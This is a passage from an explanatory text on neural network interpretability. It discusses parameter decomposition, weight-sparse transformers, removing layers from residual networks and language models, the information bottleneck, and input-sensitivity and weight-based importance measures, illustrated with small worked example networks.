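The clearest difference was in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary produces more but narrower features. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A narrow, made-up piece tends to fail the removal test because leaving it partly switched on when it isn't needed would distort the output. The stable count is good evidence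 that the number of pieces depends on the model and not just on the analyst's settings.

### A job spread over several attention heads

The model's attention layers show why the units engineers design may not match the modules training produces. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and researchers often treat each head as a module. One head in the second layer looks like a module for attending to the previous token, because that is where most of its attention goes.

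To decide how much attention to pay, a head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, and compares them. Once the query and key weights are split into pieces, the score before the final scaling is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = sum of (activation of query piece) × (strength of the pair) × (activation of key piece).

The strength of a pair also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair that was strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. Both pieces were important for more than 96% of tokens. Their largest weights were in the previous-token head, but they also had substantial weights in other heads.

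Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece in the layer did not. Removing the pair's contribution had the same effect in every head that attended strongly to recent tokens. So a pair of pieces that runs through several heads performs this function, and ablating only the most obvious head would have removed just part of it.

### Editing the weights by hand

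If the pieces are parts of the mechanism, changing one should have a predictable effect. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and report that this changed the model's behaviour in a predictable way. This is a harder test than labelling a piece, because someone can give a piece a plausible label without predicting what changing its weights would do. But this was a single edit, chosen by the people who developed the method, and it provides little evidence about the other pieces.

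The team acknowledges several weaknesses. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated calculations, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along the piece's direction or against it, as with the single piece for network B. The team is not confident that its penalties are the best choice. Its automatic labels missed that some pieces respond to a token's position in the text rather than its meaning. The decomposition also left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into predictions, which contain more than half of the model's weights. The model has 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

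### Training a network to come apart

Researchers can also train a network to be modular, rather than look for modules after training. Filan and colleagues did this for small networks that recognise digits, by adding a penalty that falls as the network becomes easier to divide into groups of neurons. The networks became more modular and lost little accuracy. This makes their structure clearer, but it doesn't ensure that each group performs a particular function.

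In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, so its role should be easier to trace. For a set of simple tasks, the team removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its answers. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing only a circuit's neurons and other units severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

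Comparing sparse and dense networks at equal loss does not show how much performance a network of a given size loses by being sparse. Every sparse network is also a possible setting of a dense network with the same layers, so the best dense one can always fit the training data at least as well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the modest claim that such models retain "some language modeling capability". Matching a dense model's performance while keeping the circuits readable would require a larger sparse network to make up for the missing connections.

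Weight-sparse models can be interpreted in unusual detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether single weights have roles that people can describe, using a sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on short stories, and an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed this test, far more than in the dense ones. Even if a weight's role is clear, its exact value may still be arbitrary because of rescaling.

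Sparse models are trained in a way that encourages modules, so finding modules in them doesn't show that ordinary networks are built the same way. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. If the translation is accurate enough, researchers could use the sparse model to study the dense one.

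### Found or imposed

Different methods divide the same network differently, which is one reason to think that modules come from the method. For network B, grouping by connections puts the two hidden neurons together, the normalised cut separates them but allows six equally good divisions, and the decomposition gives one piece per neuron. Spectral clustering also returns as many groups as the user specifies, even if the network has none.

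Parameter decomposition doesn't require choosing the number of modules in advance, but it assumes that modules exist. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they penalise decompositions that need many pieces at once. They add in a footnote that this first requires accepting that such mechanisms can be said to exist outside toy networks. A method that rewards sparse explanations will tend to produce them. The failure under a longer adversarial search also suggests that some of the separation in this model is approximate.

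The case for found modules rests on results that were not guaranteed by how the methods define a module. Watanabe and colleagues recovered three networks that they knew were there, and earlier decomposition methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models. The split between a + b and c + d remained when either half of the network's weights was removed, and the number of pieces in the language model stayed the same when many more were available.

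I find this second case convincing for particular modules, such as the two copies of addition, but not yet for a whole language model dividing cleanly into modules. It would help to decompose a model with randomised weights as a control, like the one Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders. If that model needed as few pieces per token, and they were as easy to label, then the sparse pieces in the trained model would be weak evidence of what it had learned.

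## What the layers do and whether some can be removed

Engineers design a network's layers, so researchers don't have to search for them as they do for modules, but it is less clear whether each layer has a distinct function. In the textbook account of an image network, the first layers detect edges, the next ones combine edges into shapes or parts, and the last ones recognise whole objects. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trace this account to research on the brain. Cells at early stages of the visual system respond to edges and bars in a small part of the view, and cells at later stages respond to shapes and then to objects.

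If the picture were accurate, one sentence per layer would explain much of a network. Another proposal is to merge or remove layers until little is left to explain.

The evidence for the textbook picture is mixed. Brigo found no sign of it in the weights of a small digit network. Network dissection supports it better, since many neurons in the scene network's last convolutional layer matched objects. But others in that layer still matched simpler properties, such as materials and colours.

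### When several layers amount to one

Without activation functions, two layers with weights W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2 compute

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2),

which is a single layer with weights W2W1. Network A without its ReLUs becomes (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2. This is correct when one or both inputs are on, but gives 2 instead of 0 when neither is.

A ReLU network collapses in the same way, but only locally. Each ReLU either passes on its sum unchanged or gives zero, so the whole network is one weighted sum as long as the same neurons stay active. For non-negative inputs, network A computes x1 + x2 when that total is at most 1, and 2 − x1 − x2 when it is larger.

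A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own weighted sum. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) shows that, with m inputs and n hidden layers of k neurons each, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to k^(mn). Because the number of layers is in the exponent, adding layers can raise this limit much faster than adding width. We could replace any ReLU network with a list of its regions and their weighted sums, but the list might be far too long to read.

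### A line folded ten times

The tent function shows how much depth can save. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute it for these inputs:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

This stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half. If we apply T to its own output, the graph has two tents and four straight pieces, and each further application doubles the number of pieces. Ten applications give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces and take ten hidden layers of two neurons each, or 20 neurons in total.

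In a single hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off at one value of x, so it adds at most one kink to the graph. The 1,024 pieces meet at 1,023 kinks, so the layer needs at least 1,023 neurons.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) turned this kind of counting into a general proof. Adding a function with p straight pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while applying one to the output of the other can give p·q. So successive layers can multiply the number of pieces, while neurons within a layer only add to it. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) shows that the sides can also be curved, since any function that rises from 0 to a single peak of height 1 and falls back to 0 doubles its peaks in the same way.

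A network with a single hidden layer needs many neurons to copy the folded line even roughly. Telgarsky considers evenly spaced points labelled alternately 0 and 1. The ten-layer network labels 1,024 such points correctly, but by Telgarsky's bound, a network with one hidden layer of 127 neurons mislabels at least a sixth of them.

All ten layers of the tent network do the same thing, and none is more abstract than another, which doesn't fit the textbook picture of layers. Each layer is also necessary. If we remove any one, the output falls to 0.5 at every point with the label 1 and rises to 1 at half of the points with the label 0. Making this network shallower would make it harder to understand, because "fold the line in half ten times" is a much shorter explanation than a list of 1,023 kinks.

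### How far real networks resemble the tent

Ordinary networks seem to have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) found that the number stays small throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help. It also cites work by Ba and Caruana, who could often train shallow networks to imitate deep ones. So although the tent proves that some functions need depth, the functions networks usually learn may not need it.

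How much depth helps also depends on how a network's size is measured. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) measure the size of the weights instead of the number of neurons. For ReLU networks, they multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output, then add up the products. In the tent network, each layer multiplies this total by 2 + 4 = 6, so ten layers reach 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A network with a single hidden layer that produces the same graph has 50 times as many neurons, but its total is only about 2 million.

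Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks with one input, depth adds very little freedom once this total is limited. The tent network can oscillate so fast because each layer doubles the slope, which reaches 1,024 after ten layers. Telgarsky had already noted that a simple analysis based on slope can erase the benefit of depth.

This matters for interpretation because weight decay penalises large weights, not the number of neurons. A network trained with it is therefore under less pressure to use its depth for rapid folding. It may use its depth for something else, but theory about functions of one input can't establish whether it does.

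### Giving a layer back its untrained weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tested whether a trained layer had learned anything important by undoing its training and leaving the other layers as they were. They did this in two ways. Re-initialisation restores the exact random weights the layer had before training, while re-randomisation draws new ones from the same distribution. Neither set of weights contains anything from the training data, but the other layers may have adapted to the layer's initial weights during training.

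In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons for handwritten digits, giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer's weights to their values before training was also very damaging, but resetting any later layer this way did almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if this reset ruins the network, and ambient if it hardly matters. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not predict whether it was critical or ambient.

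The network was still using the later layers, since giving them new random weights did so much harm. An untrained layer scrambles the activations it receives, but always in the same way, so the other layers can adapt to the result. New random weights scramble the activations in a way the other layers have not adapted to. A neuron in an untrained layer may respond quite reliably to some property even though training did not give it that role.

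Zhang and colleagues found that the layers became more robust when they made the network wider, and less robust when they gave it small colour photographs, which are harder to classify than digits. They conclude that only a few layers of a large network are critical when its task is easy.

Layers that are ambient individually are not necessarily ambient together, so a network may not be able to do without all of them. In a five-layer version of the digit network, each layer above the first could be reset on its own, but resetting them all at once seriously harmed performance. When the team chose every other layer, about half could be reset together.

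### Layers that add to a running total

Veit and colleagues ran a harsher test by removing one layer completely from a 15-layer network of the older VGG design, in which each layer receives only the output of the one before. Removing any layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance, which is unsurprising, since the next layer then received activations unlike any it had received in training.

They got a very different result for residual networks. In these, each block of layers adds its output to its input:

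yi = yi−1 + fi(yi−1).

Here yi−1 is what block i receives and fi is the calculation it performs. If we remove the block, yi−1 passes on unchanged. Veit and colleagues removed single blocks from a 110-layer residual network that has 54 blocks. Removing a block had a noticeable effect only if that block also shrinks the image.

They explain this by treating the network as a collection of paths. Data can go through each block or skip it, so three blocks give 2³ = 8 paths and 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴. Removing one block closes half of the paths, whereas removing a layer from a VGG network closes its only path. If the paths work like the members of a committee, performance should decline gradually as they disappear. It did, both when the team removed more blocks and when they shuffled the order of the blocks. With ten blocks missing, the error rate was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact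 network.

The paths are less independent than this suggests. The second block receives y0 + f1(y0) as a single sum, and we can split its output into one part for each path only if f2 is linear, which ReLU is not. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. The paths are a useful way to think about the network, but they are not separate calculations that we could interpret one by one.

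Veit and colleagues also asked which paths matter in training. A path's gradient, meaning its influence on the weight adjustments, shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. More than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that most paths were short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. Long paths were therefore unnecessary for training this network, although a trained network might still use them.

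If so, a shallower network should do nearly as well when trained from scratch. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches per block had an error rate of 6.42% on the same photographs. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights had rates of 6.61% and 6.37%. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes similar work in which wide, shallow residual networks outperformed very deep, thin ones.

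Zhang and colleagues show how much this depends on the task. The table gives error rates for residual networks in which they reset one block, froze every block except the first in each stage at its random initial weights throughout training, or removed those blocks before training.

| Task | Network | Intact | One block reset (average) | Most blocks frozen | Most blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
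| Small photographs, 10 classes | ResNet50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | ResNet152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The last column doesn't depend on the original depth, because the same few blocks remain. On the small photographs, those few blocks do nearly as well as 152 layers. On ImageNet, the extra blocks of ResNet152 reduce the error rate by almost ten percentage points, and more than half of that gain remains if those blocks are never trained. Random layers can evidently be useful, so even a clear benefit from depth doesn't show that each layer has learned a step that people could name.

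### Removing layers from language models

Transformers have the same additive structure as residual networks, with the residual stream as the running total. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that a run of layers should be removable if the residual stream points in nearly the same direction before and after it. For each run of n layers, they measured

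d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine of the angle between the two directions),

which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite ones. If a layer adds something a tenth as long as the existing total and at right angles to it, the direction turns by 5.7 degrees and d is only 0.03. They removed the run with the smallest d, then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

They tested the result on MMLU, multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Accuracy stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. The drop came once they had removed 45–55% of the layers for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for Qwen models. In most models, the easiest layers to remove were deep ones, but not the very last.

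The models' loss on ordinary text, however, rose slowly and steadily from the first layer removed, even after healing. Removing any number of layers also hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers store much of the knowledge, while later ones are important for higher-level calculations such as mathematical reasoning.

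Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without fine-tuning the models afterwards. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and the middle layers were the most robust. The paper proposes four overlapping stages, in which a model combines tokens into words and phrases, builds up features, turns them into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction. These stages form a hierarchy of a kind, but each spans many layers, and in the last two the model is choosing an output rather than computing ever more abstract properties of the input.

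In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models perform longer chains of calculation. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half contributed much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and skipping them had less effect on later calculations. The models did not appear to use more of their depth on questions that needed more steps. The team also fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of 20 would correspond to layer 20 of 40. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar calculations over more layers instead of adding new kinds at the end.

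### Replacing a run of layers with one matrix

These experiments don't show whether researchers removed the right layers. To find out, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided four models into pairs of neighbouring layers and tried removing every combination of up to six pairs (up to four in the largest model), which produced about 53,000 pruned models. In each model, three to five pairs, usually including the first ones, were critical: removing any one of them more than doubled the model's perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better.

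They also tested a repair that collapses each run of missing layers into a single matrix. They fitted the matrix to reproduce the run's effect as closely as possible, then built it into the weights of the layer before. The table gives the perplexity for the best choice of eight layers, with and without this repair.

| Model | Layers | Intact | Eight removed | Eight removed, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
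| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 26.5 | 73.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 32.0 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.7 | 33.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

A matrix can therefore replace a good part of what several layers compute, but no single weighted sum can replace all of it, even for the eight most favourable layers. For Llama, the matrix removes a little under half of the added loss (loss is the logarithm of perplexity).

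The repair also changes which layers are best to remove. Without it, the best choice of eight or more layers was always two or three separate runs of consecutive layers, and the best single run was 18% to 588% worse. After repair, the best choice was one run, sometimes with a second. Choosing the layers that turn the residual stream least, a method similar to that of Gromov and colleagues, gave a perplexity 11% to 189% above the best possible after repair. So a layer's importance depends on which other layers are missing and on how the rest of the model can compensate.

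### What a removable layer proves

If removing a layer does little damage, the layer may be redundant, may make only small corrections, or may matter in ways the test does not detect. Each possibility has different consequences for interpretation.

If two layers are redundant, each can cover for the other, and removing both should cost more than the two separate costs combined. Su and colleagues measured this as

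interaction = cost of removing both − cost of removing the first − cost of removing the second.

Outside the critical layers, the interaction was positive for nearby layers and close to zero for layers more than about ten apart. It remained when the team replaced each removed layer with its average contribution, so it isn't due only to losing a constant that later layers depend on. Nearby layers therefore seem to share work. This makes it hard to say what any one layer contributes, but each contribution can still be meaningful, just as two copies of a neuron can both have a clear label.

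The idea that each layer makes a small correction works better for layers that are far apart, where the drops in performance from removing each one roughly add up. Parts of a network that have little effect on average can still be important for some inputs, as were the neurons that the scene network needed to recognise ski resorts. A layer could be just as important for a few kinds of text, even if removing it barely changed the score on a general test.

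Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide damage that affects every answer. Suppose a model chooses between two options and scores the right one 3 points higher, which gives it a probability of 95%. If removing a layer lowers the difference to 1 point, the probability falls to 73% and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31, but the model still picks the right option. This fits the flat accuracy and steadily rising loss that Gromov and colleagues found.

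It also offers another explanation for the mathematics results. A ten-step solution is right 90% of the time if each step is right 99% of the time, but only 60% of the time if each step is right 95% of the time. Slight damage to every prediction could therefore ruin long solutions, even if the missing layers had no special role in reasoning. This can't explain the results on HellaSwag, which needs no chain of steps, so later layers may still do a different kind of work. A fair test would compare short and long problems that need the same operations.

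Removing layers is not a good way to understand a network. The 24 layers left in a pruned Llama model are no easier to interpret than the original 32. Since the pruned model gives different outputs, an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

### Layers as coarser descriptions

We can also study a layer by asking what information it discards. Physicists have a method for discarding detail in steps, called the renormalisation group. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom points up or down. We can group the atoms into blocks of three, replace each block with the direction of its majority, and then do the same to the blocks. After a few rounds, only patterns that extend over large distances remain.

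Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, showed that one version of this method has the same mathematical form as a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, early networks that learn to reproduce the statistics of their data without labels. The hidden neurons of each layer correspond to the blocks. On this view, a layer would describe the whole input at a certain scale, and a neuron would represent the typical state of a region.

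This suits magnets, whose behaviour over long distances depends little on the details, but it works badly for some tasks. Suppose a network must report whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. Two inputs on and three inputs on have the same majority but different answers, so summarising the inputs by their majority loses the information the task needs. The mapping also doesn't cover networks that learn to predict labels or the next word, which must keep any information that helps the prediction, whatever its scale.

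Mele and colleagues apply coarse-graining within a single layer. They record only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative, keep a few of the neurons, and measure how much harder it becomes to distinguish the layer's states. If p is how often each full pattern occurs, and p̄ is the estimate one gets by sharing out probability equally among the patterns that look alike after the reduction, the loss is the mapping entropy:

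S = sum over patterns of p · ln(p / p̄).

If we treat any activation above zero as "on", the two hidden neurons in network A are both off in a quarter of cases, only the counting neuron is on in half, and both are on in a quarter. If we keep just the counting neuron, the last two patterns look alike and p̄ is 3/8 for each, so S = ½·ln(4/3) + ¼·ln(2/3) ≈ 0.04. Keeping just the "both are on" neuron merges the first two patterns and gives the same value. The counting neuron's actual activation of 0, 1 or 2 distinguishes all three patterns, but the on/off version loses this distinction. Mele and colleagues accept the loss because on/off patterns are easy to count.

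In a student network built from exact copies of a teacher's neurons, the method kept one copy of each, though it had no information about the teacher. Training produces only near-copies. In trained students, the smallest selection that represented all the teacher's neurons equally had 4 of the student's 10 neurons when the teacher had two, and 15 of 25 when the teacher had five.

The team also trained a network of 30 hidden neurons to classify artificial patterns. The network developed two kinds of neuron, one sensitive to a small part of the input and the other to a wave across the whole input, and either kind was enough for the task. The method almost always selected neurons of a single kind, but training changed which kind it selected, except in the smallest selections. Networks pruned to these neurons usually did better than networks pruned to random selections of the same size, especially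 when few neurons remained. The method can therefore identify which neurons a summary of the layer should include, but people still have to work out what those neurons mean. The experiments used networks with one hidden layer, so they don't show that successive layers give increasingly coarse summaries.

A summary is easiest to interpret when the layer is narrow and people know what it should contain. Antal, Chesebro and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Occam's Razor*, trained a network to predict the orbits of two bodies from both masses, their closest distance, and the angular speed at that point. In their equations, the mass of the orbiting body has no effect, and the other three numbers determine only the orbit's shape and size. For example, doubling the central mass and multiplying the speed by √2 gives the same orbit. Two middle neurons should therefore be enough, and the team reports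 that the method recovered the known combinations. As with the spring, the neurons can encode the two quantities in an arbitrary form.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that the layers of any deep network should form such summaries. Their theory uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells us about another. A good layer T would keep as much information as possible about the answer Y and as little as possible about everything else in the input X. In symbols, it would minimise

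I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. Each layer would then have a meaning in terms of the distinctions between inputs that it keeps.

In the "exactly one" task with four equally likely cases, the input contains 2 bits and the answer 1 bit. Network A's hidden layer has three patterns, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so it keeps 1.5 bits. These include the whole answer, but not which input is on. Network B's hidden layer also keeps 1.5 bits, including the whole answer, but loses the difference between no inputs being on and both being on. The theory gives the two layers the same score, although their neurons have different meanings. It also gives no reason to prefer neurons over directions, since mutual information stays the same if we rotate a layer's activations or recode them in any other reversible way.

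In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks train in two phases. A layer first gains information about both the input and the answer, then slowly loses information about the input. They argued that this second phase, compression, makes networks work well on new data.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers usually measure the information in a layer by sorting its activations into bins, and the result can depend on the bins and the activation function. The earlier networks mainly used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Suppose a tanh neuron with a weight of 1 receives the inputs 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Its activations are 0.46, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.96, which fall into three bins of width 0.1. If training increases the weight to 3, all four activations fall into the bin between 0.9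 and 1, so the neuron seems to have lost all information about its input, even though the exact activations still differ. With ReLU and a weight of 3, the activations would be 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, all in separate bins.

Saxe and colleagues found compression in trained networks that used tanh, but generally not in those that used ReLU. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on new data. It also occurred without the randomness in training that was supposed to cause it. These results undermine compression as a general account of what layers do.

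Saxe and colleagues found support for a narrower version of the idea. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, hidden layers lost information about that part, even while their total information about the input increased. Describing a layer by the information it loses can therefore be informative, provided one first specifies which properties of the input to look for.

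## How the output responds to small changes in the input

Even without knowing what a network's neurons and layers do, we can measure how its output depends on its inputs. The simplest measurement concerns a very small change to one input. The local sensitivity of an output y to input xi is the partial derivative

si = ∂y/∂xi,

which is the rate at which y changes when xi changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same.

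At the point (0.6, 0.2), network A outputs 0.8 and network B outputs 0.4. Near this point, A computes x1 + x2 and B computes x1 − x2, so the sensitivities are (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. If we raise x2 from 0.2 to 0.3, A's output rises to 0.9 and B's falls to 0.3.

To first order, changing the inputs by small amounts d1 and d2 changes the output by s1·d1 + s2·d2, where s1 and s2 are the sensitivities. In a ReLU network, this formula is exact until some neuron switches on or off. For network A, the nearest place where that happens is the line x1 + x2 = 1, at a distance of 0.14 from our point. Further away, the formula can fail. If x2 rises to 0.6, the formula gives an output of 1.2, but the actual output is 0.8, the same as at the start.

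The mixture of A and B, with a share α for A, has sensitivities (1, 2α − 1). Raising x2 lowers the mixture's output if α is below 0.5 and raises it if α is above 0.5. The training data don't determine α, so they don't determine even the sign of the sensitivity to x2. The derivative describes each network correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a fact about the task.

### Computing sensitivities

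Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training, also gives the sensitivities to the inputs. With one hidden layer, it works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record the slope of each neuron's activation function. For ReLU, this is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't.
2. Multiply each neuron's outgoing weight by its slope.
3. For each input, multiply these numbers by the weights that lead from the input to the neurons, and add up the results.

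For x1 in network A at (0.6, 0.2), this gives 1·1·1 + (−2)·0·1 = 1. The second term is zero because the second neuron is inactive. In deeper networks, the procedure repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, working back from the output. A single pass gives the sensitivity to every input.

To compare sensitivities, we have to put the inputs on a common scale. The output's sensitivity to a length is 1,000 times smaller when the length is measured in millimetres than when it is measured in metres. Suppose a model's output changes by 0.02 per degree of temperature and by 0.0001 per pascal of pressure. If temperature typically varies by 10 degrees and pressure by 1,000 pascals, a typical change in temperature changes the output by 0.2, and a typical change in pressure changes it by 0.1. Temperature then has twice the effect of pressure, although the sensitivity per unit is 200 times as large.

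The choice of scale is partly a judgement about which changes are realistic. In *NNVA*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to stand in for a yeast-cell simulation that takes hours on a supercomputer. The experts who built the simulation chose a range for each of its 35 adjustable inputs, and the team rescaled each range to run from −1 to 1. If the experts had chosen a range twice as wide for one input, the sensitivity to that input on the new scale would have doubled.

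### Summaries over many points

Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, summarise each input's sensitivities over a dataset by their mean, their standard deviation and the square root of their mean square. They tested this on simulated data that followed

Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 + noise,

with a third input, X3, that had no effect. The sensitivity to X1 should be 2·X1, which is negative as often as positive. In the trained network, its mean was indeed about 0, but its standard deviation was about 2, so the mean alone would have made X1 look irrelevant. The sensitivity to X2 was almost constant at −0.5, and X3 had a mean and standard deviation close to 0. Real data can have the same pattern. In a network that predicted Madrid's electricity demand, warmer weather lowered demand in winter, when people heat their homes, and raised it in summer, when they cool them.

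These summaries can hide large differences between networks. For inputs spread evenly over the unit square, networks A and B both have sensitivities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each input. Yet at every point in the square where the derivatives exist, one sensitivity has the same sign in both networks and the other has a different sign in each.

Pizarroso and colleagues say that any network that predicts the output precisely enough will have the same derivatives, whatever its structure and training. Networks A and B are a counterexample if precision means accuracy on the training examples. The claim is safer if precision means accuracy throughout a region, but even then a tiny error can have a steep slope. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to the output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative by up to 1.

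### Reading importance from the weights

Before derivatives became easy to compute for any network, researchers often estimated an input's importance directly from the weights. In a method that G. D. Garson published in 1991, each hidden neuron divides its importance among the inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their weights. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the formula. If wji is the weight from input i to neuron j and vj is the neuron's outgoing weight, input i scores

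sum over neurons j of |vj| · |wji| / (|wj1| + |wj2| + …),

and the scores are then converted to percentages.

Taking absolute values makes it impossible to see when two effects cancel. Consider the network

output = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1).

For positive inputs, the output is x2, so x1 has no effect. Garson's method gives x1 a score of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and x2 a score of 0.5, or 75% and 25%. Rescaling the second neuron, by multiplying its incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, changes the percentages to 55% and 45%.

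In 2002, Olden and Jackson proposed keeping the signs and adding up the products wji·vj, a measure known as connection weights. In the example, x1 then scores 1 − 1 = 0 and x2 scores 1, which is correct. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested the measure on simulated data for which they knew the true order of importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although it was the most common one in ecology.

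That result depends on the relationships they simulated. The table shows what the measures give for the two networks in the running example.

| Measure | A: x1, x2 | B: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Garson | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Connection weights | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Sensitivity at (0.6, 0.2) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connection weights are the sensitivities the network would have if all its hidden neurons were active. In network A, they are all active when x1 + x2 is above 1. In network B, the two hidden neurons are never active together, so the zeros don't describe its behaviour for any input. *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction* warns about weights that cancel and large weights on connections that are rarely active.

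Garson's method is still in use. *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* applied it in October 2025 to a network that calculates the concentrations of two pollutants from two electrical currents. In the network's first hidden neuron, the currents have weights of −1.5 and 2.4, so they affect the neuron in opposite directions, but the method counts only the sizes of the weights.

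### Sensitivity between neurons and layers

If we stop backpropagation at a hidden neuron, we get the output's sensitivity to that neuron. If we start it from a hidden neuron, we get that neuron's sensitivity to the inputs. At (0.6, 0.2), the sensitivity of network A's output to its "both inputs are on" neuron is −2, but that neuron's sensitivity to each input is 0. A small change in the inputs therefore can't affect the output through this neuron, although changing the neuron directly would. The output's sensitivity to the inputs doesn't show this, because it sums the effects of all routes through the network.

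*Bilateral Sensitivity Analysis for Understandable Neural Networks* defines a measure of this kind for any pair of neurons or layers. Its test case is an oil reservoir, where a network learned how the liquid coming out of production wells depends on the water pumped into injection wells. The paper uses the sensitivities to describe which wells are connected underground, so a sensitivity can have a physical interpretation even if no hidden neuron does.

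Sensitivities to hidden neurons are harder to compare. If we rescale network A so that the −2 becomes −1, the output's sensitivity to that neuron halves, although the network still computes the same function. Only the product of the neuron's sensitivity to an input and the output's sensitivity to the neuron is unaffected by the rescaling.

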